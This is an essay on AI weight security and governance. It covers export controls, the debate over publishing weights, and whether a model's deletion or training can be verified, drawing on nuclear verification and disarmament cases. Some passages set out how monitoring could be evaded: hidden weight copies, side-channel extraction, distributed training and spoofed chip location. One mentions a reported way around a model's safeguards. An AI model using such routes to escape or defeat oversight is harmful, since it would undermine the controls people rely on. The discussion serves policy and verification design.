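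These defences do not fail independently, so having several gives less protection against the failure of any one. A thief who steals the weights also escapes most of the measures against misuse, because the provider's filters are not part of the weights and a little retraining can remove the model's trained refusals. That leaves only hardware controls, which have to stop someone who needs a single server. Together, the defences work much better against a group that wants to train its own model or abuse one that a company hosts.

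States that give up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also get help with peaceful nuclear energy in return. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), another proposal in Hatz's review, follows this model by pairing restrictions on chips with a promise to share the benefits of AI widely. For weights, the natural offer is hosted access, which lets a customer use a model over the internet without receiving the file.

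### Export controls on weights, 2025 and 2026

BIS based its January 2025 rule on that offer. Besides the controls on chips, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An exemption allowed companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, to receive these weights in any of those places. BIS would normally refuse a licence for almost everyone else. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

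It also did not restrict published weights, because American export regulations do not apply to published software. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes one exception, for a version of an open-weight model that a company had retrained using at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ computing operations.

A licence requirement restrains companies that obey the law but not thieves, so the rule could reduce theft only indirectly, by keeping the files out of badly protected data centres abroad. It was meant to prevent the first loss, and its preamble included no way of handling the second.

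The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. Officials were told not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier.

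Sources differ on whether the AI Diffusion Rule was formally rescinded. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the regulations still contained the rule because BIS had not yet published the notice needed to change them. A year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. The difference has not mattered in practice, because the administration stopped enforcement before compliance was due.

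The order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, by contrast, was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. It named two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and set no threshold of computing power. It covered sending either model out of the United States, which would include the weights. It also covered releasing either model to a foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A foreign national meant anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident.

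In the letter, Commerce took the new position that using a hosted model is an export. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had gone beyond the law.

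An essay in the Harvard Law Review also doubts the government's position. A customer who sends a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The regulations do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of its source code. That weakens an objection the government might raise, that enough answers would let a rival copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that access to the weights themselves probably would count as an export, because they are the technology.

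*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order came after Amazon told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards. No theft or leak prompted it. Anthropic says the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, but the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

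On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not change the rules for Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

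| Measure | What needed a licence | Use over the internet | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of January 2025, not enforced | Exporting advanced chips, or closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Free | Free, unless heavily retrained |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or releasing either to a foreign national | Licence needed for foreign nationals | Not covered |
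| Letter of 26 June 2026 | As before, except for named partners and Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 | Free for those exempted | Not covered |
| Withdrawal of 30 June 2026 | Nothing for these two models | Free | Not covered |

The 2025 rule was meant to keep the model's weights in safe places while letting people around the world use the model. The 2026 order restricted use too. We can't tell from either whether the law can contain a model after it is stolen.

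The order may also have made the offer of hosted access less attractive. Customers abroad who had done nothing wrong lost both models for more than two weeks because of a dispute between an American company and its government. A foreign government choosing between relying on American models and insisting on having weights in its own country now has a good reason to prefer the weights.

### Open-weight release

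An owner who publishes weights chooses the situation that the first-loss argument is meant to prevent. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, notes that people and companies can then customise the model beyond the developer's control. The owner cannot undo the release, so the decision to publish has to be right the first time.

In July 2026 several large technology companies published an open letter that supported open-weight models and warned against "premature restrictions". The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

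Some of the earlier alarm can fairly be called premature. The wave of abuse that people predicted after the LLaMA leak does not appear in the record, and a ban in 2023 would have stopped a great deal of useful research for little visible gain. Supporters of open weights can also point to the June order, which would not have disrupted a hospital or laboratory running an open-weight model on its own machines. Similarly, when Hugging Face's investigators needed help studying an attack, closed models refused and open ones helped. A restriction in one country may also achieve little if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally good model, as Moonshot did about eight months after GPT-5 came out.

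The companies have commercial interests, though this does not make the letter wrong. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, but OpenAI signed even though it sells access to closed models. Developers of closed models could also profit from rules that kept free competitors off the market.

Opponents of open release argue from what happens when a developer discovers a danger late, so their case does not depend on past releases having done harm. A company that hosts its model can still switch it off, but one that has published the weights cannot switch off the copies that others hold. Tests before release help, but testers look for the dangers they can think of, and outsiders will go on finding new ways to use the model for years. Waiting delays the public benefit by some months but lets the developer decide later whether to publish.

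Opponents can also answer the point about foreign competitors. An equally good free model makes restraint pointless only if it has the same dangerous ability. At the frontier, free models often do not yet have that ability, and a delay of several months is long enough to find and fix many of the software flaws that a model like Mythos could exploit. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether anyone uses it to find and fix them. Defences against dangerous abilities in biology take longer to build, so a few months would give less protection and opponents would have to argue for a longer delay.

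TechRadar reports that on the same weekend the letter circulated, the White House accused China of "large scale" theft from American companies in building its open-weight AI, and named Moonshot. If the accusation is right, abilities that closed developers tried to keep to themselves have already reached the public through someone else's release. Supporters of open weights could argue that this proves restrictions on American publishers are futile, while opponents could argue that it proves theft and open release are one problem, because a thief who publishes does more damage than one who does not.

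The two sides disagree less about most models than the letter suggests. Publishing a model no more dangerous than those already free to download adds little risk, and few of the arguments against open release apply to it. The dispute is mainly about the first model to make a new dangerous ability freely available. Holding that model back works only while every developer able to build one does the same, because a single release makes the ability available to everyone.

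## Whether the destruction of a model can be verified

A government alarmed by a model might ask the developer to delete it, and other governments would then want proof. States have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads since the 1990s. A state has to convince foreign inspectors that it has destroyed a warhead without revealing how the warhead was built.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design

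The arms treaties between the United States and Russia limit deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can count from the silos, submarines and bombers that carry them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a treaty on warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would need a way to check the warheads themselves. Inspectors cannot open a warhead and look inside, because the design is secret and Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others make such weapons.

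To verify that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled, inspectors would track the closed container said to hold it. They would seal and tag the container when the warhead leaves its missile, check the seals at each stop, and monitor every way in and out of the area where technicians take the weapon apart. This continuous record, called the chain of custody, can show that the same container arrived, but not what was inside.

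Inspectors can use an information barrier to check the container's contents. An instrument behind the barrier measures the container's radiation, compares it with limits the two sides agreed beforehand, and shows only a green or a red light. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, describes the barrier as one of several tools for maintaining the chain of custody.

The host needs to know that the instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspectors need to know that a green light is genuine. Because the instrument would probably stay with the host between inspections, the host might be able to tamper with it.

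### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway exercises

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on these problems from 1996 to 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), the project's instrument was to check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold set for the facility. It would use gamma rays for the first two checks and a neutron count to determine the mass.

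Three green lights would show that a state had handed over weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it had handed over a warhead. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the working group considered confirming that items were warheads or parts of them. It chose the easier goal because the harder one raised far greater security concerns. The material would at least have stayed under monitoring permanently. By contrast, the United States could at any time have taken back the 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium that it had placed under voluntary safeguards in 1993.

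By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations let the project end the next year. Neither country ever submitted material under it. Mayhew reports that American and Russian scientists kept testing a prototype until 2010 and that their work satisfied Russian security officials. The IAEA would still have had to do its own authentication of the equipment. The parties had also not agreed on when material would count as irreversibly removed from military use.

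Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection at a mock dismantlement plant, with Norway playing the nuclear-weapon state and Britain the inspector. During a visit in June 2009, the teams field-tested their technology for the first time, using two information barriers they had designed together, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). They chose to verify the dismantlement of a single warhead out of many, which a presentation by the UK-Norway Initiative (2011) calls the "easiest" task.

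Neither project verified the destruction of a real warhead, but they produced working prototypes and a better idea of what goes wrong. A separate American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that participants could easily lose confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### The zero-knowledge method

An information barrier still measures the secret information and then has to keep it from leaking. Glaser and colleagues proposed a method that avoids measuring it. Their method is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

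They explain it with marbles. Suppose Alice has two bags of 40 marbles and wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold the same number without telling him what it is. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If those buckets started with 713 marbles each, Bob counts 753 in both. He knows that the bags match, but he cannot work out that each held 40 because he never saw the starting count of 713. If Alice had rigged one pair, she would get away with it only if Bob left that pair until last, a chance of one in ten.

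With warheads, one "bag" is a reference weapon that both sides accept as genuine and the other is the weapon to be dismantled. A machine fires neutrons through each weapon at a bank of detectors. In the version that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos, the host secretly preloads the detectors with a negative of the reference weapon's image. If a genuine warhead would add 1,200 counts at a particular spot and the agreed total is 5,000, the host preloads 3,800 there. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture. If somebody has removed plutonium, some totals will be wrong.

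A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to suit a fake. But the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object, so each round has a one-in-two chance of exposing the fraud. After five rounds the chance is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, or 97 per cent,

which Glaser gives as 95.

In the 2012 simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), a fuller paper in *Nature*, also relied on calculations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reported that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later used the method to compare physical objects. The method still needs a genuine warhead as a reference. Inspectors might get one by choosing a warhead at random from a deployed missile, where a state is unlikely to keep fakes.

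### Warheads that nobody declares

None of these methods would reveal a warhead that the host had left in a tunnel. Inspectors could watch the destruction of every declared weapon and still not know whether the declaration was complete. Baker explains that international inspectors looking for secret nuclear sites rely on their own limited information and on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them. They can also compare how much material a state produced with how much remains, as the IAEA did in South Africa, but old records are never exact.

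Nuclear treaties can tolerate some uncertainty because a small amount of cheating brings a small gain. The Trilateral Initiative used an informal yardstick, which Shea calls "the 1 percent solution": a breakout involving about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. A state that owned 4,000 warheads and hid 40 would be at that level but would still have given up 99 per cent of its force. A developer that had 200 copies of a model and hid one would have given up nothing, because it could replace the other 199 by copying it.

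### The same promise for a model

A model is easier to inspect than a warhead in one respect. While the model is in use, the developer can give inspectors a hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, without revealing the weights. Inspectors can later use the hash to confirm that they have the right file, and erasing it is simple, but they cannot confirm that no other copy exists.

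In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strong limits on AI development, but his reasons are technical. Developers train a frontier model on many chips, which hold many copies of the weights between them, and save numerous checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) along the way. A checkpoint from a few days before the end of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model but has a different hash.

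Logs that nobody can alter would help, but they might not record every copy. Barnett notes that someone might extract weights through a side channel, for instance by measuring physical signals a chip gives off as it works. This would be far easier for a developer than for an outside thief, because the developer controls the building and the machines.

### Proving that a device is empty

Computer scientists have a method for showing that a single device has erased its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes it for small devices such as sensors. The inspector sends as many random bits as the device can store. The device overwrites its entire memory with them, then sends them back. Random bits cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of them has had no room for anything else.

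If the device secretly kept *k* bits of its old data, it would have to guess *k* of the random bits, with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of success. For only 100 bits, that is about one in 10³⁰. Checking a one-terabyte drive this way over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take 800 seconds in each direction, or about 27 minutes in all. Later protocols avoid sending so much data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes one in which the inspector sends a short random value that the device uses to fill its memory.

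The proof holds only if the device has a known, fixed amount of memory, nobody has modified its hardware, and it gets no outside help during the test. Perito and Tsudik were worried about malicious software on a device whose owner was honest. Under a treaty, the owner is the suspect and could install extra memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens the third condition with protocols that work even if the device has an accomplice elsewhere, as long as communication between them is relatively slow.

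None of these improvements deals with a copy on another device. If the developer put the file on a spare drive the day before the inspection, the proof would be correct but the model would still exist. Inspectors would have to test every device that might hold the file, including devices they don't know about. Erasure proofs are better suited to smaller jobs, such as checking that servers leaving a monitored data centre are blank.

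### Why quantum data would be different

The destruction of a model is hard to verify because ordinary data can be copied. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, illustrate this with a safe. If Alice lends Bob a locked safe and he returns it unopened, she knows that he cannot get at the contents even if he finds the key later. But if she sends him an encrypted file, he can copy it before deleting it. As *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes, any certificate he sends can convince her only that he has deleted one copy.

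Quantum states cannot in general be copied, and measuring them disturbs them. Broadbent and Islam use both facts to let Bob prove that he has deleted a message from Alice. Alice encodes random bits in single particles, choosing between two incompatible encodings for each particle, and uses the bits in the first encoding to scramble her message. To delete the message, Bob measures every particle as if it were in the second encoding. This destroys the bits he would need to unscramble the message. It also gives correct results for the particles that were in the second encoding, and Alice can check those. Bob's list of results is the deletion certificate, and Alice can trust it even if he later obtains the key.

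The scheme needs only simple quantum equipment, but it does not solve the problem for AI. Chips need the weights as ordinary data to run a model, so anyone who uses the weights has them in a form that can be copied. A developer could put only the decryption key into quantum form, which would take far fewer particles than a terabyte of weights. But once someone reads the key to run the model, the key also becomes ordinary data that can be copied.

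Certified deletion therefore suits a party that stores a file without ever opening it. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) reports an extension that detects the theft of a stored file. If that became practical, it might protect a backup of some weights, though not the copies in use.

### Breakout times

Breakout time is how long a party that has given up a capability would need to regain it. Consider a developer that has deleted its model from 1,500 servers, as many as 30,000 agents might need, but has kept one copy on a drive. Loading the one-terabyte file onto the first server takes 800 seconds, as before. Each server that has a copy can then pass it to another, so the number of copies doubles every 800 seconds. After 11 doublings there are 2,048, more than enough, and the total time is

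12 × 800 = 9,600 seconds,

or 2 hours and 40 minutes. Starting the software and fixing faults might stretch this to a day.

A disarmed nuclear state with no hidden fissile material has to produce some before it can build a weapon. The Soviet Union took about four years to test a bomb after Fuchs supplied the design. A formerly armed state could well be faster, because it would still have experienced people and perhaps some of the old plants. Even one year would be 365 times as long as the one day the developer would need.

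This comparison is arguably unfair because it sets a cheat against an honest party. A state that has hidden a warhead can also break out at once, and a developer that has kept no copy has to train the model again. The table compares cheats with cheats and honest parties with honest parties.

| What the party kept | Nuclear state | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| A finished warhead, or one copy of the weights | Almost no time, but only the warheads it hid | About a day, for as many copies as it has chips to run |
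| Fissile material, or chips and training data | The time needed to build weapons | Weeks or months of training |
| Only people and know-how | The time needed to make material and build weapons | The time needed to get chips, then train |

The first row gives the fairest comparison for cheating, and the developer still has the advantage because it gets everything back and needs to hide much less. The second row shows that even honest deletion causes only a short delay if the developer keeps its chips. That delay also shrinks as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. After one year, a training run that took 90 days would take 30 days on the same chips at the low end of that range, and a day and a half at the high end.

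### Chips, training runs and workloads

Most verification proposals therefore focus on chips and how they are used. The treaty Barnett has in mind would ban training above a set amount of computing, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. It would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade.

Locating chips is the most developed part of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's answer within two milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.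 But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make them. Some older chips have been smuggled and lack proper records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check for forbidden training. Nuclear test bans have the help of about 300 sensor stations, which Baker describes as detecting the sound waves and airborne particles from an explosion. A training run produces nothing comparable, so inspectors would have to account for how the chips spend their time. A data centre with 50,000 chips has

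50,000 × 24 × 30 = 36 million chip-hours

in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can confirm what the chips did in 95 per cent of them, partly by repeating samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. That leaves 1.8 million chip-hours unexplained. A banned run that used 10,000 chips for 90 days would need 21.6 million, so the operator would have to keep cheating for a year. Twelve such data centres working together could finish in a month.

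Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of distributed training a serious problem, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. One of their more promising remedies is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow external one, which could carry text to customers but would be too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the hardware, but not to the developer's code.

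Rules about how companies use a model are harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that testing public AI products would miss secret deployments, such as a large operation running cyberattacks. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work its owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that one design could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. In August 2026 Barnett wrote that such mechanisms still needed to get past the prototype stage and withstand attacks by states.

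Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed also needed years of research, though they argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments might not grant that access at first. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. An AI treaty could reasonably start with counting chips in declared data centres.

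### Which promises a treaty could rely on

A promise not to train models above a certain size is the easiest to verify, because breaking it takes thousands of chips working for weeks. Verification will become harder as training gets more efficient. Barnett says controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, which is far from the case today.

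Inspectors could also verify a promise not to run a model at scale if they knew where the large clusters were and could check what was running on them. They could not verify a promise not to run it at all, because they would have to monitor even single servers. Barnett thinks containing a dangerous model in this way may be prohibitively difficult.

A developer's declaration that it had deleted a model would be worth having, even though inspectors could not confirm it. The developer would have to withdraw the model from its products, and employees would know that any further use broke the treaty. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claim. An employee who handed over a hidden copy would give other governments strong evidence of a breach, although the developer could claim that someone had stolen the copy before the deletion.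 If nobody came forward, those governments would still have to plan for the possibility that a copy existed.

A stronger promise is most likely to be possible for a model that rival governments have monitored since before its training began. If the model had only ever run in a sealed data centre, inspectors would have a chain of custody for every device that had held it, and could require an erasure proof from each one. These proofs would be strong evidence that no copy survives, but not conclusive, because the developer might have got the weights out through a side channel. This approach could not be used for any model that already exists.

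## Nuclear disarmament in South Africa, Libya and Ukraine, and whether AI has an equivalent

A few governments have given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them, a step specialists call rollback. South Africa dismantled bombs it had made itself, Libya gave up equipment for making them, and Ukraine sent Soviet warheads to Russia. A company or government that wanted to give up a dangerous AI model might look to these cases for a method, as might the governments deciding whether to believe it.

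In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) counts South Africa, Iraq and Libya as the three major cases in which international inspectors systematically checked that a state had disarmed. He is an American weapons engineer who took part in all three. Iraq had to accept inspectors after losing a war in 1991, so its case is a poor guide to voluntary disarmament. Ukraine disarmed voluntarily, but without systematic international checks.

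### South Africa's six bombs

By late 1989 South Africa had six complete nuclear devices, along with the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons, explains that the government wanted a deterrent because it felt threatened and isolated. Cuban forces in Angola eventually numbered 50,000, and other countries were restricting arms sales to South Africa because of its racial policies. The government planned to neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb, and it never went further than that. If an attack had threatened, it would have told the United States privately, and if no help came, it might have revealed the bomb publicly or tested one underground.

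By the end of the 1980s the outside threat had receded. Stumpf says the bombs were no longer needed and might even be a liability, while joining the NPT offered diplomatic advantages. He was a senior nuclear official, so he had some reason to present the decision favourably. Some outside writers suspect that the white minority government also did not want to leave the bombs to its successor.

On 26 February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk gave the written order to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. The state arms company melted down the uranium cores and returned the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation, about 15 kilometres away. None of it left the country, and the last of it reached the corporation during the night of 5 September 1991, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect.

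### How inspectors judged whether anything was missing

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October, but did not say that some of it had come from bombs. The treaty did not require South Africa to say so. The IAEA's first report on the stock, in September 1992, did not mention a weapons programme either, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. De Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993.

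PNNL, an American government laboratory, interviewed former inspectors about their work for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. One said that the bombs were already ingots in a safe when the inspectors first arrived. The inspectors could weigh the ingots, but they could not determine from the weight whether there had once been more.

They began with a balance of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, called tails, so

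uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses.

If the plant had made more bomb material than South Africa declared, the two sides of its material balance should not match. The IAEA (1992) calculated these balances and audited the plants' records. It found apparent discrepancies at both the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material, and a larger plant designed to make reactor fuel.

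The balance was imprecise because the tails contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did. The tails filled more than 270 cylinders, and the operators had never measured them precisely because they thought them nearly worthless. If the tails contained, for example, 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the measurement could be wrong by 5 per cent, the error could be 100 kilograms, roughly the amount in two of South Africa's bombs.

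An inspector therefore tried to work out how much the pilot plant could have produced. South Africa had kept detailed operating records for about 15 years, and the team reviewed many thousands of them, including those for periods when the plant was shut down.

The shutdowns mattered a great deal. By Stumpf's account, the plant first yielded highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and closed in February 1990, about 145 months later. A runaway chemical reaction stopped it in August 1979, and it did not yield any more until July 1981. For about seven months in 1986 it made fuel for a power station instead. That leaves roughly

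145 − 23 − 7 = 115 months.

An inspector who assumed steady production throughout would have overestimated the output by about a quarter and might have accused South Africa of hiding uranium that never existed.

The inspector who made the estimate told PNNL that he did not know the declared figure until he had finished, so he could not have steered his answer towards it. He also said the team would have had no chance without South Africa's cooperation. South African scientists explained how the plant worked and how some of the uranium had been lost in chemical reactions.

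The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the amounts the pilot plant could have produced were consistent with the amounts declared. Further work had also greatly reduced the discrepancy in the plant's uranium-235 balance. These findings don't prove that nothing was missing, because the estimate had a margin of error and could not cover a plant that nobody knew about. The agency had no information suggesting that one existed.

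South Africa is still the only practical case of inspectors trying to verify how much an enrichment programme produced outside safeguards, according to VERTIC (2021), a British organisation that works on treaty verification. Kelley cites *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) and dates the official end of checks on South Africa's declaration to 1995. The IAEA did not give the country its broadest assurance, that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, until 2010.

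### What counted as destroyed, and what South Africa kept

Checking the weapons themselves took much less work than checking the uranium figures, largely because little was left to check. The inspectors spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium figures, while Kelley, the only vetted weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, needed about 30 person-days in the field to check the weapons.

The team also had to decide when a bomb part counted as destroyed. Its standard was that nobody could still measure or reproduce the part's critical dimensions, that nobody could recognise what it had been for, or that restoring it would be no quicker or cheaper than making a new one. The inspectors applied similar reasoning to two shafts in the Kalahari desert that South Africa had dug for an underground test. Workers filled them with sand and concrete until reopening them would be harder or more expensive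 than digging new ones. (On the first attempt, air trapped under the sand blew some of it back out.)

The documents were harder to account for. De Klerk ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993, officials finished on 23 March, and he told parliament about the programme the next day. Inspectors could still compare log books for the weapons with the serial numbers on surviving parts, but they could not show that nobody had kept a photocopy of a drawing. Destroying the papers also destroyed evidence, and Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is to analyse the evidence before anyone destroys it. The IAEA also lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

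South Africa kept the uranium because other governments trusted it and the IAEA could keep checking the stock. Research reactors can use highly enriched uranium too, and the country used some for fuel and for making medical isotopes. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the seven bomb cores had contained 385 kilograms in all, or

385 ÷ 7 = 55 kilograms each.

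At the end of 2014, by one estimate, South Africa still had between 220 and 250 kilograms of unused uranium enriched to 80 or 90 per cent, which would be enough for four bombs of the old design. It had therefore given up its bombs but not the ability to make more, though inspectors would probably notice if it took back the uranium to do so. The United States wanted South Africa to send most of its highly enriched uranium abroad.

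### Libya's centrifuges and documents

Libya had no bomb and said it had never enriched uranium. It had bought centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, from the Khan network. By April 2002 it had partly assembled three groups, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer type. Parts for these began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came.

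The network had also supplied documents on how to design and make a weapon. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components, and found no sign that it had tried.

Libya renounced its nuclear programme on 19 December 2003. Kelley describes it as a failing programme that Libya gave up after watching the invasion of Iraq. Years of sanctions and talks with Britain and the United States may have mattered as much. Kile writes in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons* that governments lifted the remaining sanctions in 2004.

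Other governments did not trust Libya as they had trusted South Africa, so they did not let it keep its equipment, even under inspection. The United States removed the centrifuge parts, the weapon documents and a storage cylinder of uranium gas. The IAEA checked what Libya had bought by examining equipment, taking samples and interviewing members of the network. Two inspectors with security clearances from nuclear-weapon states read the weapon documents and then checked whether Libya had any ability to build what the documents described.

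Removing the documents could not prove that Libya had no copies or had never passed any on. In August 2004 the IAEA said it still had to verify that Libya had not given the warhead design to anyone else, according to Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004). Four years later the agency considered the issues it had reported to its board settled, though it could not fully reconstruct parts of the programme.

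The IAEA calls a state's account "consistent" when it fits everything the agency has found. It uses the weaker term "not inconsistent" when it has too little information to confirm the account but nothing credible that contradicts it. The agency described Libya's account of its nuclear programme as a whole as "not inconsistent".

### Ukraine's inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, on missiles and at bomber bases, but the codes to launch them stayed in Moscow. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have found a way around the locks, though how long that would have taken is still disputed. Without the codes, Ukraine's position was a little like that of a thief who has an encrypted copy of a model but not the key.

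Ukraine needed money and recognition, and neither Russia nor the United States wanted another nuclear power. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States gave it money to help it disarm. That December, in Budapest, Russia, Britain and the United States gave assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders and not use force against it, but they did not guarantee military help.

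The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. The IAEA did not verify their destruction, although an arms treaty allowed American inspectors to check the elimination of missile silos. Ukraine kept its nuclear power stations, its scientists and a factory that had built some of the largest Soviet missiles, but it had no enrichment plant to make material for new warheads.

Even without systematic inspections, each train that took warheads to Russia left Ukraine with fewer of them, because Ukraine could not have kept duplicates.

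### What later events did to the incentive to disarm

In 2011 Libyan rebels, with help from NATO air strikes, overthrew and killed the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Many people have concluded that a government should never give up nuclear weapons. During the bombing of Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament deal a way of disarming the country before attacking it.

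John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because it could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and no Western state would guarantee its security. Russia's invasion in 2022 made his argument look much stronger.

Mariana Budjeryn, whose history *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) covers Ukraine's decision, is more cautious. In her view Ukraine gave up the option of becoming a nuclear power, which is less than a working deterrent. To use that option, it would have had to build its own system for controlling and maintaining the weapons while its economy was collapsing and it needed Western support. A nuclear-armed Ukraine might have deterred Russia in 2022, but it might also have faced sanctions or a crisis with Russia in the 1990s.

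The Libyan case is weaker evidence that a state should keep its nuclear programme. Libya had spent two decades on its programme without enriching any uranium, so eight more years would probably not have given Gaddafi a bomb by 2011. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, attributes much of Libya's failure to weak state institutions, which more centrifuges would not have fixed.

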